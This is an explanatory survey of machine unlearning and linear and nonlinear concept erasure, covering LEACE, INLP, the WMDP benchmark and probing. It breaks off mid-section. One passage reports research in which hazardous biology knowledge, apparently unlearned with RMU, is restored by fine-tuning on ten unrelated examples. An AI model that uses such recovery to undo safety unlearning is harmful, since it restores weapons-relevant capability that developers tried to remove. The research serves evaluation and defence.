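# Knowledge that seemed removed from a model's internals and was later recovered

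## What it means to remove knowledge from a model

Knowledge removal is the attempt to make a trained neural network lose something specific it learned, such as a person's private details or the background knowledge for building a weapon, while keeping its other abilities intact. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces early interest in it to European data protection law, which lets people demand the deletion of their personal data. Copyright and the misuse of language models became motives later.

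Nobody knows how to locate the numbers in a neural network that hold one fact and delete only those, so researchers can't directly check that a fact is gone, as they could with a deleted row in a database. They have to rely on indirect evidence. Some researchers looked inside the network, found no trace of the knowledge, and took that as evidence of removal. In several well-documented cases, other researchers later recovered the knowledge.

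### Weights, activations and the residual stream

Most of the networks discussed here are transformer language models. Training adjusts a model's weights, typically billions of numbers, which then stay fixed while people use the model. To process a text, the software splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vectors that the layers compute are called activations, and the model computes new ones for each input.

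Each token position has a vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a typical model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. Each layer adds to the stream twice. An attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward sublayer transforms the vector at its own position. After the last layer, an output layer converts the vector into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) points out that because the contributions add up, later components can read or amplify a signal from an early layer. The signal remains available until a later layer adds something that cancels it.

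Researchers train a probe, which is a small classifier or decoder, on a model's activations while the model stays frozen. The linear probe in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) computes a weighted sum of an activation vector x using learned weights W, then converts it to a probability with the sigmoid function, P(y=1|x) = σ(xW). Such a probe might learn to tell from the activations at layer 15 whether a sentence concerns a city in Europe. Nonlinear probes can also detect patterns that no weighted sum reveals.

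The logit lens needs no training. It passes the activations of an intermediate layer directly to the model's own output layer, skipping the remaining layers. On a sentence about the capital of France, the lens may already rank "Paris" first halfway through the network. But it detects only what a layer holds in the output layer's format. If a layer rotated all its vectors, no information would be lost and later layers could undo the rotation, but the lens would return nonsense.

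### Editing activations and editing weights

Concept erasure is one of two practices whose names suggest deletion. It transforms a model's activations so that a chosen attribute can no longer be predicted from them. For instance, the vector that a model computes for a short biography may reveal the subject's gender. An erasure step alters the vector so that a classifier using it predicts gender no better than it would without it. Erasure does not change the weights that produced the vector.

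Unlearning changes the weights themselves, and aims to do so without the expense of training the model again from scratch. The developer supplies a forget set, the data whose knowledge should go, and a retain set, the data on which performance should hold. In experiments on TOFU, a benchmark of fictitious biographies, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, used a forget set of 400 question-and-answer pairs about 20 invented authors, and further questions outside that set showed whether the model kept the rest. The usual procedure continues training on a combined objective,

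L_f(θ) + α · L_r(θ),

where θ stands for the weights, L_f penalises success on the forget set, L_r penalises lost performance on the retain set, and α sets the balance. In many methods L_f depends only on the probabilities of output tokens. Such an objective rewards a model for no longer producing the answer and is indifferent to what happens further inside.

Researchers measure success against a reference model trained from scratch without the forget set. For TOFU, this would be a model that never saw the 20 invented authors. *On the Limitations and Prospects of Machine Unlearning for Generative AI* (2024) defines the reference model's weights as those that minimise the training loss on the remaining data alone. Retraining a large model for every deletion costs too much, so practical methods only approximate this result. The paper formulates the approximation as matching the unlearned model's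 output distribution to the reference model's, but two models with matching output distributions can still differ internally.

Even the reference model, which is retrained without the excluded documents, can reconstruct part of what they contained from the documents that stayed in. An image generator that never saw a copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still draw something that resembles him, which is one reason Bogen and colleagues put the customary label "gold standard" in quotation marks. They also insist on separating removal from suppression, which makes knowledge harder to express but leaves it in the weights. The survey *SoK* (2025) sorts unlearning methods by which of the two they are designed to achieve. It treats suppression as the more pragmatic aim, because thorough removal often means changing every parameter, and complete erasure is hard to guarantee.

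### Output, activations, weights

"The model has forgotten the year" can mean at least three things. The output claim is that the model does not produce the year when asked about it. The activation claim is that nobody can read the year from the activations the question produces. The weight claim is that the weights contain no information about the year. Each claim is stronger than the one before, because the output comes from the activations, and the activations come from the weights and the question. If the weights contain no information about the year, it can't appear in the activations or the output unless the question itself reveals it. But the model may fail to output a year that can be read from its activations, and the weights may contain information about the year even if nobody can read it from those activations.

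Reisizadeh and colleagues give a harmless example in which the output claim holds but the activation claim fails. Their news data includes a question about the year the entertainer Paul O'Grady hosted a certain party. The correct answer is 2005. After unlearning with negative preference optimisation, a method that trains the model away from the forget-set answers, the model answered 2004. A decoder the researchers had trained on the activations at layer 28, three layers before the last, produced 2005. The decoder could have learned to answer with years and guessed the right one by luck, so this example only illustrates the gap between the two claims.

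The same paper shows with a little algebra why such a gap can exist at all. Write R for the final activation vector and WR + b for the logits. Suppose there is a direction v for which Wv has the same value in every entry. Moving R along v then adds one constant c to all logits, and softmax cancels it, since

exp(V_i + c) / Σ_j exp(V_j + c) = exp(V_i) / Σ_j exp(V_j).

A network could store the year as a position along v, slightly further out for 2005 than for 2004, without changing the output probabilities. A probe that measures R along v would recover the year directly.

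Their theorem extends this to directions that barely affect the output. Let ε measure how far Wv departs from a constant, and let μ_S be the average position along v for a given sensitive content S. The output then contains at most ε² · Var(μ_S) of information about S, while R contains at least ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²), where N(μ_S) is the entropy power of μ_S, a measure of its spread, and τ² is the variance of the noise along v. Because ε depends on the output layer and the other quantities depend on the layers before it, leakage at the output can shrink to zero while the internal signal stays intact. The proof assumes Gaussian noise that is independent of the question and the content. It shows that a model can be in this state, but experiments are needed to determine whether real unlearning produces it.

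Knowledge can be absent from a model's activations but still encoded in its weights. Consider a hypothetical network in which one block of weights retrieves "1948" for questions about the origin of the World Health Organization. Unlearning leaves that block unchanged but makes a small change one layer earlier, so that any question on the topic fills the residual stream with noise. The block then receives noise and outputs noise. The year never enters the activations for such a question, so no probe of those activations, however powerful, will find it. The block's weights still encode the year, and undoing the earlier change restores the answer.

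### A definition for the weight claim

We can specify where an invented network stores the year. We can't do this for a real model, so the claim that a fact has been removed from the weights needs a definition that doesn't depend on assumptions about how the model stores facts. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) provides one, again using the example of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949.

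The true answer is 1948. Deeb and Roger treat the answer as a random variable Y, as if history could have gone either way and the training texts had reported whichever year came up. The weights θ after training then depend on Y. They also vary for reasons unrelated to Y, because training involves chance. If U is the unlearning process and U(θ) the weights that it leaves behind, the process fully removes the information if and only if

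I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If both years are equally likely beforehand, the uncertainty about Y is one bit, so a mutual information of one bit would mean that the weights determine the year. At zero, a reader with access to every weight, unlimited computing power and any method would still pick the right year only half the time. Equivalently, the unlearned weights from the 1948 history and those from the 1949 history must follow the same probability distribution. The weights may differ between training runs, but not in a way that depends on the year. A retrained reference model meets this condition, provided that none of the remaining training text reveals the year.

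The definition covers only facts that can't be guessed from general knowledge. If a model had to choose between 1948 and a million years ago as the founding date of an international health body, a rough idea of what such a body is would let it rule out the second, even if the date had never appeared in its training data. Its weights would therefore carry information about Y, and the criterion would count the unlearning as a failure unless it destroyed the general knowledge too. General knowledge doesn't help a model choose between 1948 and 1949. This restriction excludes much of what developers want to remove, such as a skill or the understanding of a field, where knowing one part helps a model infer another. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their evaluation does not extend to capabilities such as programming.

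Nobody can compute this mutual information for a real model, because the calculation would require a distribution over training runs in histories with different facts, and a developer has only one model from one history. Researchers can instead try to recover the facts. If they recover many unguessable facts at a rate well above chance, and did not supply those facts themselves, the weights contained them, but if they recover nothing, their method may have been too weak. Deeb and Roger judge that linear probes are too weak to detect information in the weights. Their own test fine-tunes a model on some forgotten facts to see whether independent ones return, and they say that passing it does not prove removal either. Their mutual information criterion remains in use as an ideal, for example in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026).

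### WMDP, the test behind much of the evidence

Much of the disputed evidence concerns hazardous knowledge, and one benchmark dominates it, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* as a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. *ICCU* (2026) lists 1,273 biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry questions, 3,668 in all, although one version of the benchmark's paper gives a total of 4,157. To avoid publishing dangerous material, the designers chose questions about precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge, so the score measures that knowledge only indirectly. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to assist an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

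Every question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The model's answer is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest logit, so a model cannot lower its score by declining to reply. Zephyr-7B, the open model used in many of these experiments, scored 65.5% on the biology questions before any unlearning.

A fall to 25% supports the output claim only for this format. Reisizadeh and colleagues observe that disturbing the ranking of a few tokens at a single output position is enough to produce it; the same model might reveal the answer in free text. The target of 25% may also be wrong. It would be right if the tested knowledge came from the corpus that the benchmark supplies as a forget set, but *SHRED* (2026) reports that this holds only weakly. A keyword from the correct answer appeared somewhere in the corpus for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity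 questions, and many of these matches were coincidental. A reference model retrained without that corpus might well score above chance.

WMDP also provides a real counterpart to the invented network with the noisy layer. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) examined a Zephyr-7B model that had undergone RMU, an unlearning method that disturbs the activations on hazardous text. The model scored 29.9% on the biology questions. The logit lens scored 31.8% at its best layer, compared with 66.2% for the original model. The knowledge appeared to be gone by both measures. Łucki and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on ten examples from the retain set, which excludes the hazardous material by design, and its score rose to 61.6%, close to the 64.4% measured before unlearning. Ten unrelated examples cannot teach a model a body of specialist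 biology, so most of that knowledge must have remained in the weights.

Li and colleagues had earlier taken near-chance results from linear probes as a sign that the unlearning method published with the benchmark did more than hide the knowledge. They had measured only activations, but their conclusion came close to a claim about the weights. Other removal methods rest on other inspections, some backed by a mathematical proof. For each method, the question is which claim the inspection supported, the one about outputs, the one about activations or the one about weights.

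## Linear concept erasure and what its guarantee proves

Linear concept erasure has the strongest theory of any removal method. It aims only to stop linear predictors from detecting a concept in a model's activations, and its most refined version, LEACE, has been proven to do so. The proof doesn't cover the weights, which erasure leaves unchanged, and a probe or the model's own later layers could still read the concept from the activations nonlinearly.

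Much of this work concerned gender. For example, developers wanted a classifier that sorts short biographies by profession without relying on the subject's gender.

### Training a classifier and deleting its direction

Early methods deleted directions that people had picked by hand, such as the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let the data choose the directions. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), begins by training a linear classifier to predict the concept. If the concept has two values, the classifier's weights form one vector w, and its prediction depends only on how far an activation x extends along w. INLP deletes that component:

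x ← x − w(wᵀx)/(wᵀw).

After this step the classifier returns the same answer for every input. A new classifier may still detect the concept along another direction, so INLP trains one on the edited vectors, deletes its direction, and repeats.

The researchers tested this on GloVe, a set of word vectors, using 7,500 words that lean male, 7,500 that lean female and 7,500 neutral ones. A linear classifier initially told the male from the female words with 100% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds and 49.3% after 35. Deleting ten hand-picked directions instead left it at 80.7%.

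One round may not be enough. Suppose the concept y and an unrelated feature e are each set to +1 or −1 by a separate coin toss, and the activation is the pair (y + e, e). Subtracting the second number from the first gives y exactly, so the best linear classifier points along (1, −1). Deleting that direction leaves only the sum, y + 2e. A classifier that guesses y = +1 whenever the sum exceeds 2, and −1 otherwise, is still right three times out of four. A second round deletes the sum too, but this erases the whole vector, including the unrelated feature e.

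Erasure causes a similar loss in real models. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers to hide gender in biographies encoded by BERT, an early transformer language model, and accuracy at predicting the profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

### Choosing the direction with the opponent in mind

INLP deletes whatever direction the current classifier uses, without asking what the next classifier could do. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, treated erasure as a game instead. One player chooses a linear predictor θ to make the prediction loss small. The other chooses a projection P, which may delete at most k dimensions, to make it large:

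min_θ max_P Σ_n ℓ(y_n, g⁻¹(θᵀP x_n)).

Here x_n is an activation, y_n the value of the concept for that input, ℓ the loss, and g⁻¹ the function, such as the sigmoid, that turns a linear score into a prediction.

For linear regression, the exact solution to the game is to delete the direction of the covariance between the activations and the concept. In the example above, y covaries with the first number and not with the second. Deleting the first number leaves e, which can't be used to predict y, and removes one dimension instead of two. The paper uses this difference between the best regressor and the covariance to prove that INLP does not in general find the smallest set of directions.

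Classification has no such formula. The game is hard to optimise because the set of allowed projections is not convex. The practical method, R-LACE, therefore enlarges the set to its convex hull and alternates between small improvements to θ and to P. The quality of the erasure depends on how well this search works.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) tested a simpler method in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. They deleted a single direction, the difference between the average vectors of the two classes, and compared this with 35 rounds of INLP on gender in word vectors. Deleting the single direction protected about as well against linear classifiers and changed the nearest neighbours of random words less, but INLP scored better on a test of stereotyped word associations. In the example, the class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their difference again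 points along the first number.

### Linear guardedness and equal averages

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) explains why equalizing the class averages worked. It proves that, under a suitable definition of protection, equal averages are necessary and sufficient for protection against linear predictors.

Let X be the activation for a random input and Z the concept. A linear predictor outputs b + AX, where b is a constant vector and A a matrix of weights. Its loss L must be non-negative and convex in the prediction. Log-loss meets this condition (it charges −ln p when the predictor gave probability p to the true answer), and so does squared error. X linearly guards Z if, for every such loss,

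inf_{A,b} E[L(b + AX, Z)] = inf_b E[L(b, Z)],

where inf is the lowest value that the predictors can reach or approach. The right-hand side belongs to predictors that ignore X altogether. Under linear guardedness, then, looking at the activation does not help.

Suppose first that the average activation is the same for every value of Z, and call it μ. By Jensen's inequality, a convex loss averaged over a class is at least as large as the loss at the class's average prediction. Because the predictor is linear, its average prediction is its prediction for the average activation. Together these give

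E[L(b + AX, Z)] ≥ E[L(b + A·E[X|Z], Z)] = E[L(b + Aμ, Z)].

The last expression is the loss of a constant predictor, so no choice of A beats the best constant.

The converse is easiest to see for a concept with values 0 and 1. The best constant predictor under log-loss always gives the probability p = P(Z = 1). If we now allow small weights on X, the slope of the expected loss with respect to those weights is

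E[(p − Z)X] = −Cov(X, Z).

A non-zero covariance therefore lets a predictor improve on the constant by leaning slightly in its direction. The covariance is tied to the averages by

Cov(X, Z) = p(1 − p)(E[X|Z=1] − E[X|Z=0]),

which is zero exactly when the two averages agree. Belrose and colleagues prove the same for any number of classes. There are infinitely many linear probes, and one calculation with averages settles the best convex loss that any of them can reach.

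### The LEACE formula

Many transformations make the covariance zero, including one that maps every activation to the same point. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the affine transformation that does it while moving the activations as little as possible in mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

In this formula, x is the activation and μ is the mean activation over the data. W is a whitening matrix, the pseudo-inverse of the square root of the activations' covariance matrix Σ_XX. A pseudo-inverse is the ordinary inverse when one exists. W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W and reverses the whitening. P is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WΣ_XZ, where Σ_XZ is the matrix of covariances between the activations and the concept.

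Read from right to left, the formula first centres the activation by subtracting μ. Multiplying by W then whitens the result, stretching and rotating the space so that activations vary equally in all directions. P picks out the part of the whitened vector that correlates with the concept, which for a two-valued concept lies along a single direction. W⁺ maps that part back into the original space, and the formula subtracts it from x.

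Whitening matters because coordinates of an activation usually share information. In the two-number example, with Z = y, LEACE subtracts (x₁ − x₂, 0), which equals (y, 0), so the activation (y + e, e) becomes (e, e). LEACE uses the second number to calculate how much of the first comes from the concept, and subtracts only that. Deleting the difference of averages by orthogonal projection would give (0, e), with a mean squared change of 2, compared with 1 for LEACE. LEACE is generally an oblique projection, whereas earlier methods were based on the assumption that the smallest edit must be an orthogonal one. Belrose and colleagues show that LEACE minimises the squared change under every norm that comes from an inner product.

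On the BERT biographies, LEACE was the only one of the three methods to reduce a logistic gender classifier to chance accuracy with a small edit, though R-LACE came close. LEACE also ran about a hundred times faster than R-LACE. Its advantage over INLP is larger for concepts with many values. To erase 18 part-of-speech tags, such as "noun" and "verb", from a BERT layer, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one.

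### A concept that passes the test and stays readable

Suppose an activation has a single coordinate x, which is 0 when the concept is 0 and either −1 or +1, with equal probability, when the concept is 1. The two values of the concept are equally common.

The average of x is 0 in both classes, so x has zero covariance with the concept and linearly guards it. LEACE therefore returns x unchanged. The best log-loss any linear predictor can achieve is ln 2, or about 0.69, the same as predicting 50% every time. But x² equals the concept in every case, so a predictor that squares x can recover the concept exactly.

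Even a linear rule can partly recover the label from this coordinate. A rule that guesses 1 when x exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise is wrong only when x is −1, so it is correct 75% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers convex losses, because accuracy isn't one. Under log loss, a linear predictor that raises its probability of a 1 at +1 has to lower it at −1, and the added loss there cancels the gain. *Null It Out* defines linear guarding by comparing a predictor's accuracy with that of the majority guess, so these data are not linearly guarded by its definition.

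*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) gives a more extreme example of the gap between loss and accuracy. A model that always assigns the correct label a probability just above one half is right every time, but its log-loss is barely below ln 2. A model whose loss is only slightly better than the constant guess's can therefore still be highly accurate.

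This matters for how researchers report probes, because many judge them by the improvement in loss. For instance, *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) scores how strongly a representation encodes a concept by how far a fitted probe's loss falls below that of the best constant predictor. The coordinate x would score zero with the logistic probe the paper uses for binary concepts.

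### Where the guarantee stops

The proof covers only linear predictors, so it doesn't apply to one that squares its input, as the example shows. Experiments with nonlinear probes also found erased concepts in real activations.

The guarantee also covers only the layer where the concept was erased. A transformer's feed-forward sublayers are nonlinear, and one of them could easily compute max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which is the absolute value of x. If it added the result to the residual stream, a linear probe at the next layer would recover the concept perfectly, even though the layer before was linearly guarded.

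The averages are also specific to the data they were computed on. Suppose that in new data the value +1 turns up three times as often as −1. The average of x among inputs with the concept then rises from 0 to 0.5, and a linear predictor can beat the constant guess, even though neither the eraser nor the model has changed. *Null It Out* attached the same condition to INLP, whose protection depends on later data coming from the distribution it was fitted on.

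The true averages and covariances are unknown, so researchers estimate them from a sample, and LEACE makes the class averages equal on that sample. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a logistic probe trained to its optimum on the same sample must then output a constant. Its chance-level performance is therefore guaranteed and provides no evidence about new data. According to their analysis, the squared difference between the class averages that remains on new data, measured in whitened coordinates, is proportional to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the size of the fitting sample.

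They measured the effect on CelebA, a set of annotated celebrity photographs, using 85 pairs of attributes and four image models. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random image with the attribute scores higher than a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance. Linear probes scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data. On new faces, linear attackers averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the model, so a small amount of information about the attributes could still be recovered linearly.

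### Concept scrubbing

Belrose and colleagues deal with the problem of later layers by applying LEACE at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit an eraser to the first layer's activations and apply it, then fit the next eraser to the activations that the edited model produces at the next layer, and continue to the last layer. Fitting all the erasers on the original model and switching them on together may fail, because an edit at one layer changes the activations that all later layers receive. INLP is too destructive for this procedure because applying it at several layers reduces a model's output to gibberish.

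The researchers scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven language models in the LLaMA and Pythia families. They fitted the erasers on about 4 million tokens and evaluated them on about 4 million more. As a control, they deleted random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model needed 0.69 bits to predict each byte of text without any edit, and the random control left this unchanged. Scrubbing raised it to 1.73 bits. Another eraser, which has the same linear guarantee but deletes the covariance directions without whitening first, raised it to 3.24 bits when removing the same concept, so the size of the increase depends heavily on what else the eraser damages.

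They read the results as strong evidence that language models rely on linearly encoded parts of speech. The Pythia figures suggest some caution, because the 12-billion-parameter model went from 0.62 to 3.20 bits, which is worse than the 2.66 bits of a baseline that knows only how frequent each token is. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should not do worse than a baseline that uses no context. Some of the increase probably comes from activations unlike any the model met in training. The random control shows that deleting a few random dimensions is harmless, but it can't show that the chosen dimensions carried only part-of-speech information.

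Scrubbing extends linear guardedness from one layer to the input of every transformer block, on the data used to fit the erasers. A block can still use the concept, because it contains a nonlinearity and could compute the absolute value of x before the next eraser acts. Removing the erasers restores the original model.

Belrose and colleagues called for behavioural tests on much narrower concepts than parts of speech. They also raised the possibility of scrubbing during training, but left open whether training would then produce a nonlinear encoding of the concept that scrubbing would not remove.

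### A leak through several labels

Erased activations usually feed another classifier. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* shows that a linear classifier trained on them for a different task, such as sorting biographies by profession, can reveal the erased concept through its answers even if the concept is linearly guarded. Several papers had assumed it could not. Their assumption would hold for information in the ordinary sense, because no processing step can add information about the concept that its input lacked. That rule fails when "information" means only what a linear predictor can extract.

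The paper first considers a classifier with two possible answers. It proves that these answers reveal no more than the guarded activations did, under the simplifying assumption that the predictors output only two different probabilities.

The protection can fail completely when a linear classifier has more than two labels. In one example, four clusters of points lie in the four quadrants of a plane, with the concept present in the upper right and lower left and absent in the other two. Both class averages lie at the centre, so the concept is linearly guarded. A linear classifier with one label per quadrant and weight vectors along (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) labels every point correctly. A second classifier given only that label can then determine without error whether the concept is present. The four scores are linear in the activation, so the concept remains linearly guarded in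 them. Choosing the largest score is a nonlinear step, and it exposes the concept.

To test this on real activations, Ravfogel and colleagues used R-LACE to hide gender in BERT's representations of biographies. Ordinary classifiers trained to distinguish between two professions leaked little about gender, on average across 15 pairs of professions. The researchers then trained one classifier to produce labels that revealed as much about gender as possible, jointly with a second that guessed gender from those labels. With four to eight labels, the two classifiers together recovered gender almost completely.

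These labels were chosen during training to expose gender and did not stand for professions. The paper acknowledges that such a leak does not show that common classifiers leak too. Belrose and colleagues correctly object that two stacked classifiers are no longer a linear setup, since the pair amounts to a small neural network with four to eight hidden units. The experiment does not refute linear guardedness, but it shows that a representation guarded against linear predictors is not necessarily safe to pass to a linear layer. Language models end in such a layer, with tens of thousands of possible tokens as labels.

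### A leak within the task's own classes

*Null It Out* warned that gender might be guarded across a whole collection of biographies but not among the nurses alone. The paper therefore used a version of INLP that trains each round's classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession. He and colleagues have since proved that, when the concept is associated with the task, activations that keep a linear signal for the task can't have both kinds of protection.

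Their main case is a hospital that shares numerical representations of chest X-rays so that others can train detectors for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The hospital wants to hide whether a patient has a chest tube, because a tube reveals earlier treatment. But chest tubes are a treatment for pneumothorax, and in the data 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

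Suppose a score is 1 for patients with a collapsed lung and 0 for everyone else. It averages 0.88 among patients with a tube and 0.11 among the rest, but global linear guardedness requires the two averages to be equal. To equalize them while still separating the diagnoses by one point in both groups, the score has to be 0.77 lower for patients with a tube than for patients with the same diagnosis and no tube. Among patients who share a diagnosis, the score then reveals who has a tube, which it didn't do before the shift.

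In general, the covariance between activations and concept is the sum of two parts. The first is the average covariance within the task's classes. The second is proportional to the difference between the classes' average activations, multiplied by the strength of the association between class and concept. Erasure makes the sum zero. If the classes' average activations still differ and class and concept are associated, the second part is not zero, so the first must cancel it. At least one class therefore retains a linear trace of the concept.

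For the experiment, He and colleagues used RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays, to encode 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. They fitted LEACE on one group of patients, trained attackers on a second and tested them on a third. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a logistic attacker given the diagnosis detected tubes with an AUROC of 0.822 before erasure and 0.606 after. Some of the remaining signal could be estimation error, because LEACE had not been fitted on the test patients. In a follow-up analysis, the researchers therefore fitted LEACE on the released data themselves, where its guarantee holds exactly. The attacker still reached 0.564 in one diagnosis group and 0.530 in the other. This purely linear leak is modest, but nonlinear attackers did considerably better.

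Erasure also reduced the performance of a linear detector of collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, and the detector went from doing better on treated cases than on untreated ones to doing worse on them. The researchers propose a variant of LEACE that equalises the averages within each diagnosis but not overall. Fitted on the released data, it reduced the logistic attacker to chance (0.502 and 0.483). On new patients it did no better than LEACE (0.624 against 0.606), probably because few patients have a tube without a collapsed lung, which left the eraser only about 100 examples from which to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. The variant did preserve much more of the detector's performance, at 0.865.

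The experiments in the original LEACE paper contain a hint of the same effect. A classifier recognised men's and women's professions at different rates, and erasing gender from the BERT activations for the biographies cut that gap from 0.198 to 0.084. When Belrose and colleagues retrained the classifier on the erased activations, the gap rose back to 0.158 and accuracy rose slightly, from 77.3% to 78.1%. The gap compares men and women within the same profession, and making their average activations equal over the whole collection does not constrain differences within a profession.

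## Nonlinear probes that recover erased concepts

LEACE prevents only linear predictors from recovering a concept, and researchers had used other classifiers to expose failed removals years before it appeared. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) examined adversarial training. In this method, a text classifier learns its main task while a second network, the adversary, learns to predict a demographic attribute of the writer from the classifier's activations. Training penalises the classifier whenever the adversary succeeds, so the attribute should gradually disappear from the activations.

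Elazar and Goldberg could still recover the attribute after training, even though the adversary's final accuracy on development data was no better than chance, which suggested removal. They trained a new classifier on the finished encoder's output for the same data, and it predicted the attribute with substantially higher accuracy than the adversary. This happened on several tasks, datasets and attributes. One likely reason is that the new classifier learned from fixed activations, while the adversary had to keep adjusting to activations that changed in response to it.

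*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) found a similar problem in word vectors that two published methods had "debiased". The methods reduced gender bias as their designers had defined it, for instance by how far a word's vector extends along the direction from "he" to "she". But the distances between the supposedly neutral words still reflected gender, so Gonen and Goldberg could recover it. If a method deletes that one direction from "nurse" and "receptionist", their other coordinates don't change, so the two words can stay close to each other and far from "captain". A nonlinear classifier can then learn which neighbourhoods contain words that people associate with women.

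### What a nonlinear probe reads

Researchers now test erasers in much the same way that Elazar and Goldberg tested adversarial training. They fix the eraser, apply it to a set of activations, and train a new probe on part of the result. They then compare the probe's accuracy on the rest with the accuracy of always guessing the most common value. The probe has to be trained from scratch because an old one may fail just because the eraser moved the activations, even if they still encode the concept.

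The usual nonlinear probe is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of linear layers with a nonlinear function between them. A simple version computes

h = max(0, W₁x + b₁), P(y=1|x) = σ(w₂ᵀh + b₂),

where x is the erased activation and training sets the weights W₁ and w₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂. Without the maximum, the two layers would collapse into one linear probe.

LEACE makes the class averages equal, but the classes can still differ in other ways. One may vary more than the other, as in the earlier example where the absolute value of a coordinate revealed the concept. The concept may also depend on an interaction between coordinates. Suppose a and b are each −1 or +1, and the concept is present exactly when they agree. Neither coordinate is informative alone, but |a + b| is 2 when they agree and 0 when they differ. The classes may also form clusters of different shapes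 around the same centre, such as a compact ball inside a ring. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each point by the labelled points closest to it, can separate these without learning a formula.

*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) measured how well nonlinear probes can recover erased concepts from current language models. The study erased three concepts (gender in biographies, sycophancy and response safety) from the middle-layer activations of 13 models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. After LEACE, no linear probe could achieve a lower loss than the best constant guess, at least on the data used for fitting. A newly trained MLP still scored 18 to 19 percentage points above the majority guess on average. After INLP, the MLP's advantage was 14 to 15 points.

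The results behind the averages differ widely between concepts. For sycophancy, a nonlinear eraser had no room to improve on the linear methods. Gender was the hardest to remove without damage, because it correlates strongly with profession.

Avitan and colleagues also deleted the two directions along which the classes' covariances differed most. This roughly halved what the MLP could recover after LEACE, to about 9 points. Differences in variance therefore probably account for a good part of what it recovered, although deleting a direction also removes any other signal along it.

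### Erasers that target nonlinear probes

Several newer methods try to close this gap. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, introduced LEOPARD, which projects activations onto a smaller subspace where the classes have distributions that are as similar as possible. For a concept with two values, it minimises the maximum mean discrepancy,

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

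Here x and x′ are erased activations from one class, y and y′ come from the other, and k is a similarity score close to 1 for nearby points and close to 0 for distant ones. If the two distributions coincide, points from different classes are on average as similar as points from the same class, and the expression is zero. With the Gaussian kernel that LEOPARD uses, it is zero only in that case. Reaching zero would therefore prevent any probe from telling the classes apart, but training only approaches zero on a sample. LEOPARD struggled to remove strong linear signals on its own and worked better when a version of LEACE removed them first.

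In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) instead train an encoder to reduce the statistical dependence between its output and the concept. They detect this dependence with smooth functions called witnesses. They warn that an encoder with too much prior training may produce representations too complex for smooth witnesses to constrain, so the defence is weakest against probes that pick up abrupt changes. A supervised version also uses labels for a task, such as predicting profession, to help the encoder keep information relevant to that task.

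Avitan and colleagues propose MANCE, which trains an MLP to predict the concept, uses the MLP's gradient to edit each activation, and trains a new MLP every eight rounds. It allows edits only along directions in which nearby unedited activations vary, on the theory that these edits do less damage to other information. When accuracy on a control concept such as profession could drop by at most one point, the strongest variant left about 1.6 points of leakage. With a limit of three points, it left 0.1 points or less, averaged over the 37 of 39 settings in which it met the limit. However, leakage was also measured with an MLP, the same kind of probe that MANCE trains against. The researchers also report each method's results from the round with the least leakage, apparently chosen on the same test data, which makes iterative methods look somewhat better than they are.

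The autoencoder of Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, comes with a theorem. An encoder e turns the activation x into a code z. A decoder d receives z together with the true value c of the concept, and has to reconstruct x. Training minimises

E‖x − d(e(x), c)‖² + λ · HSIC(z, c).

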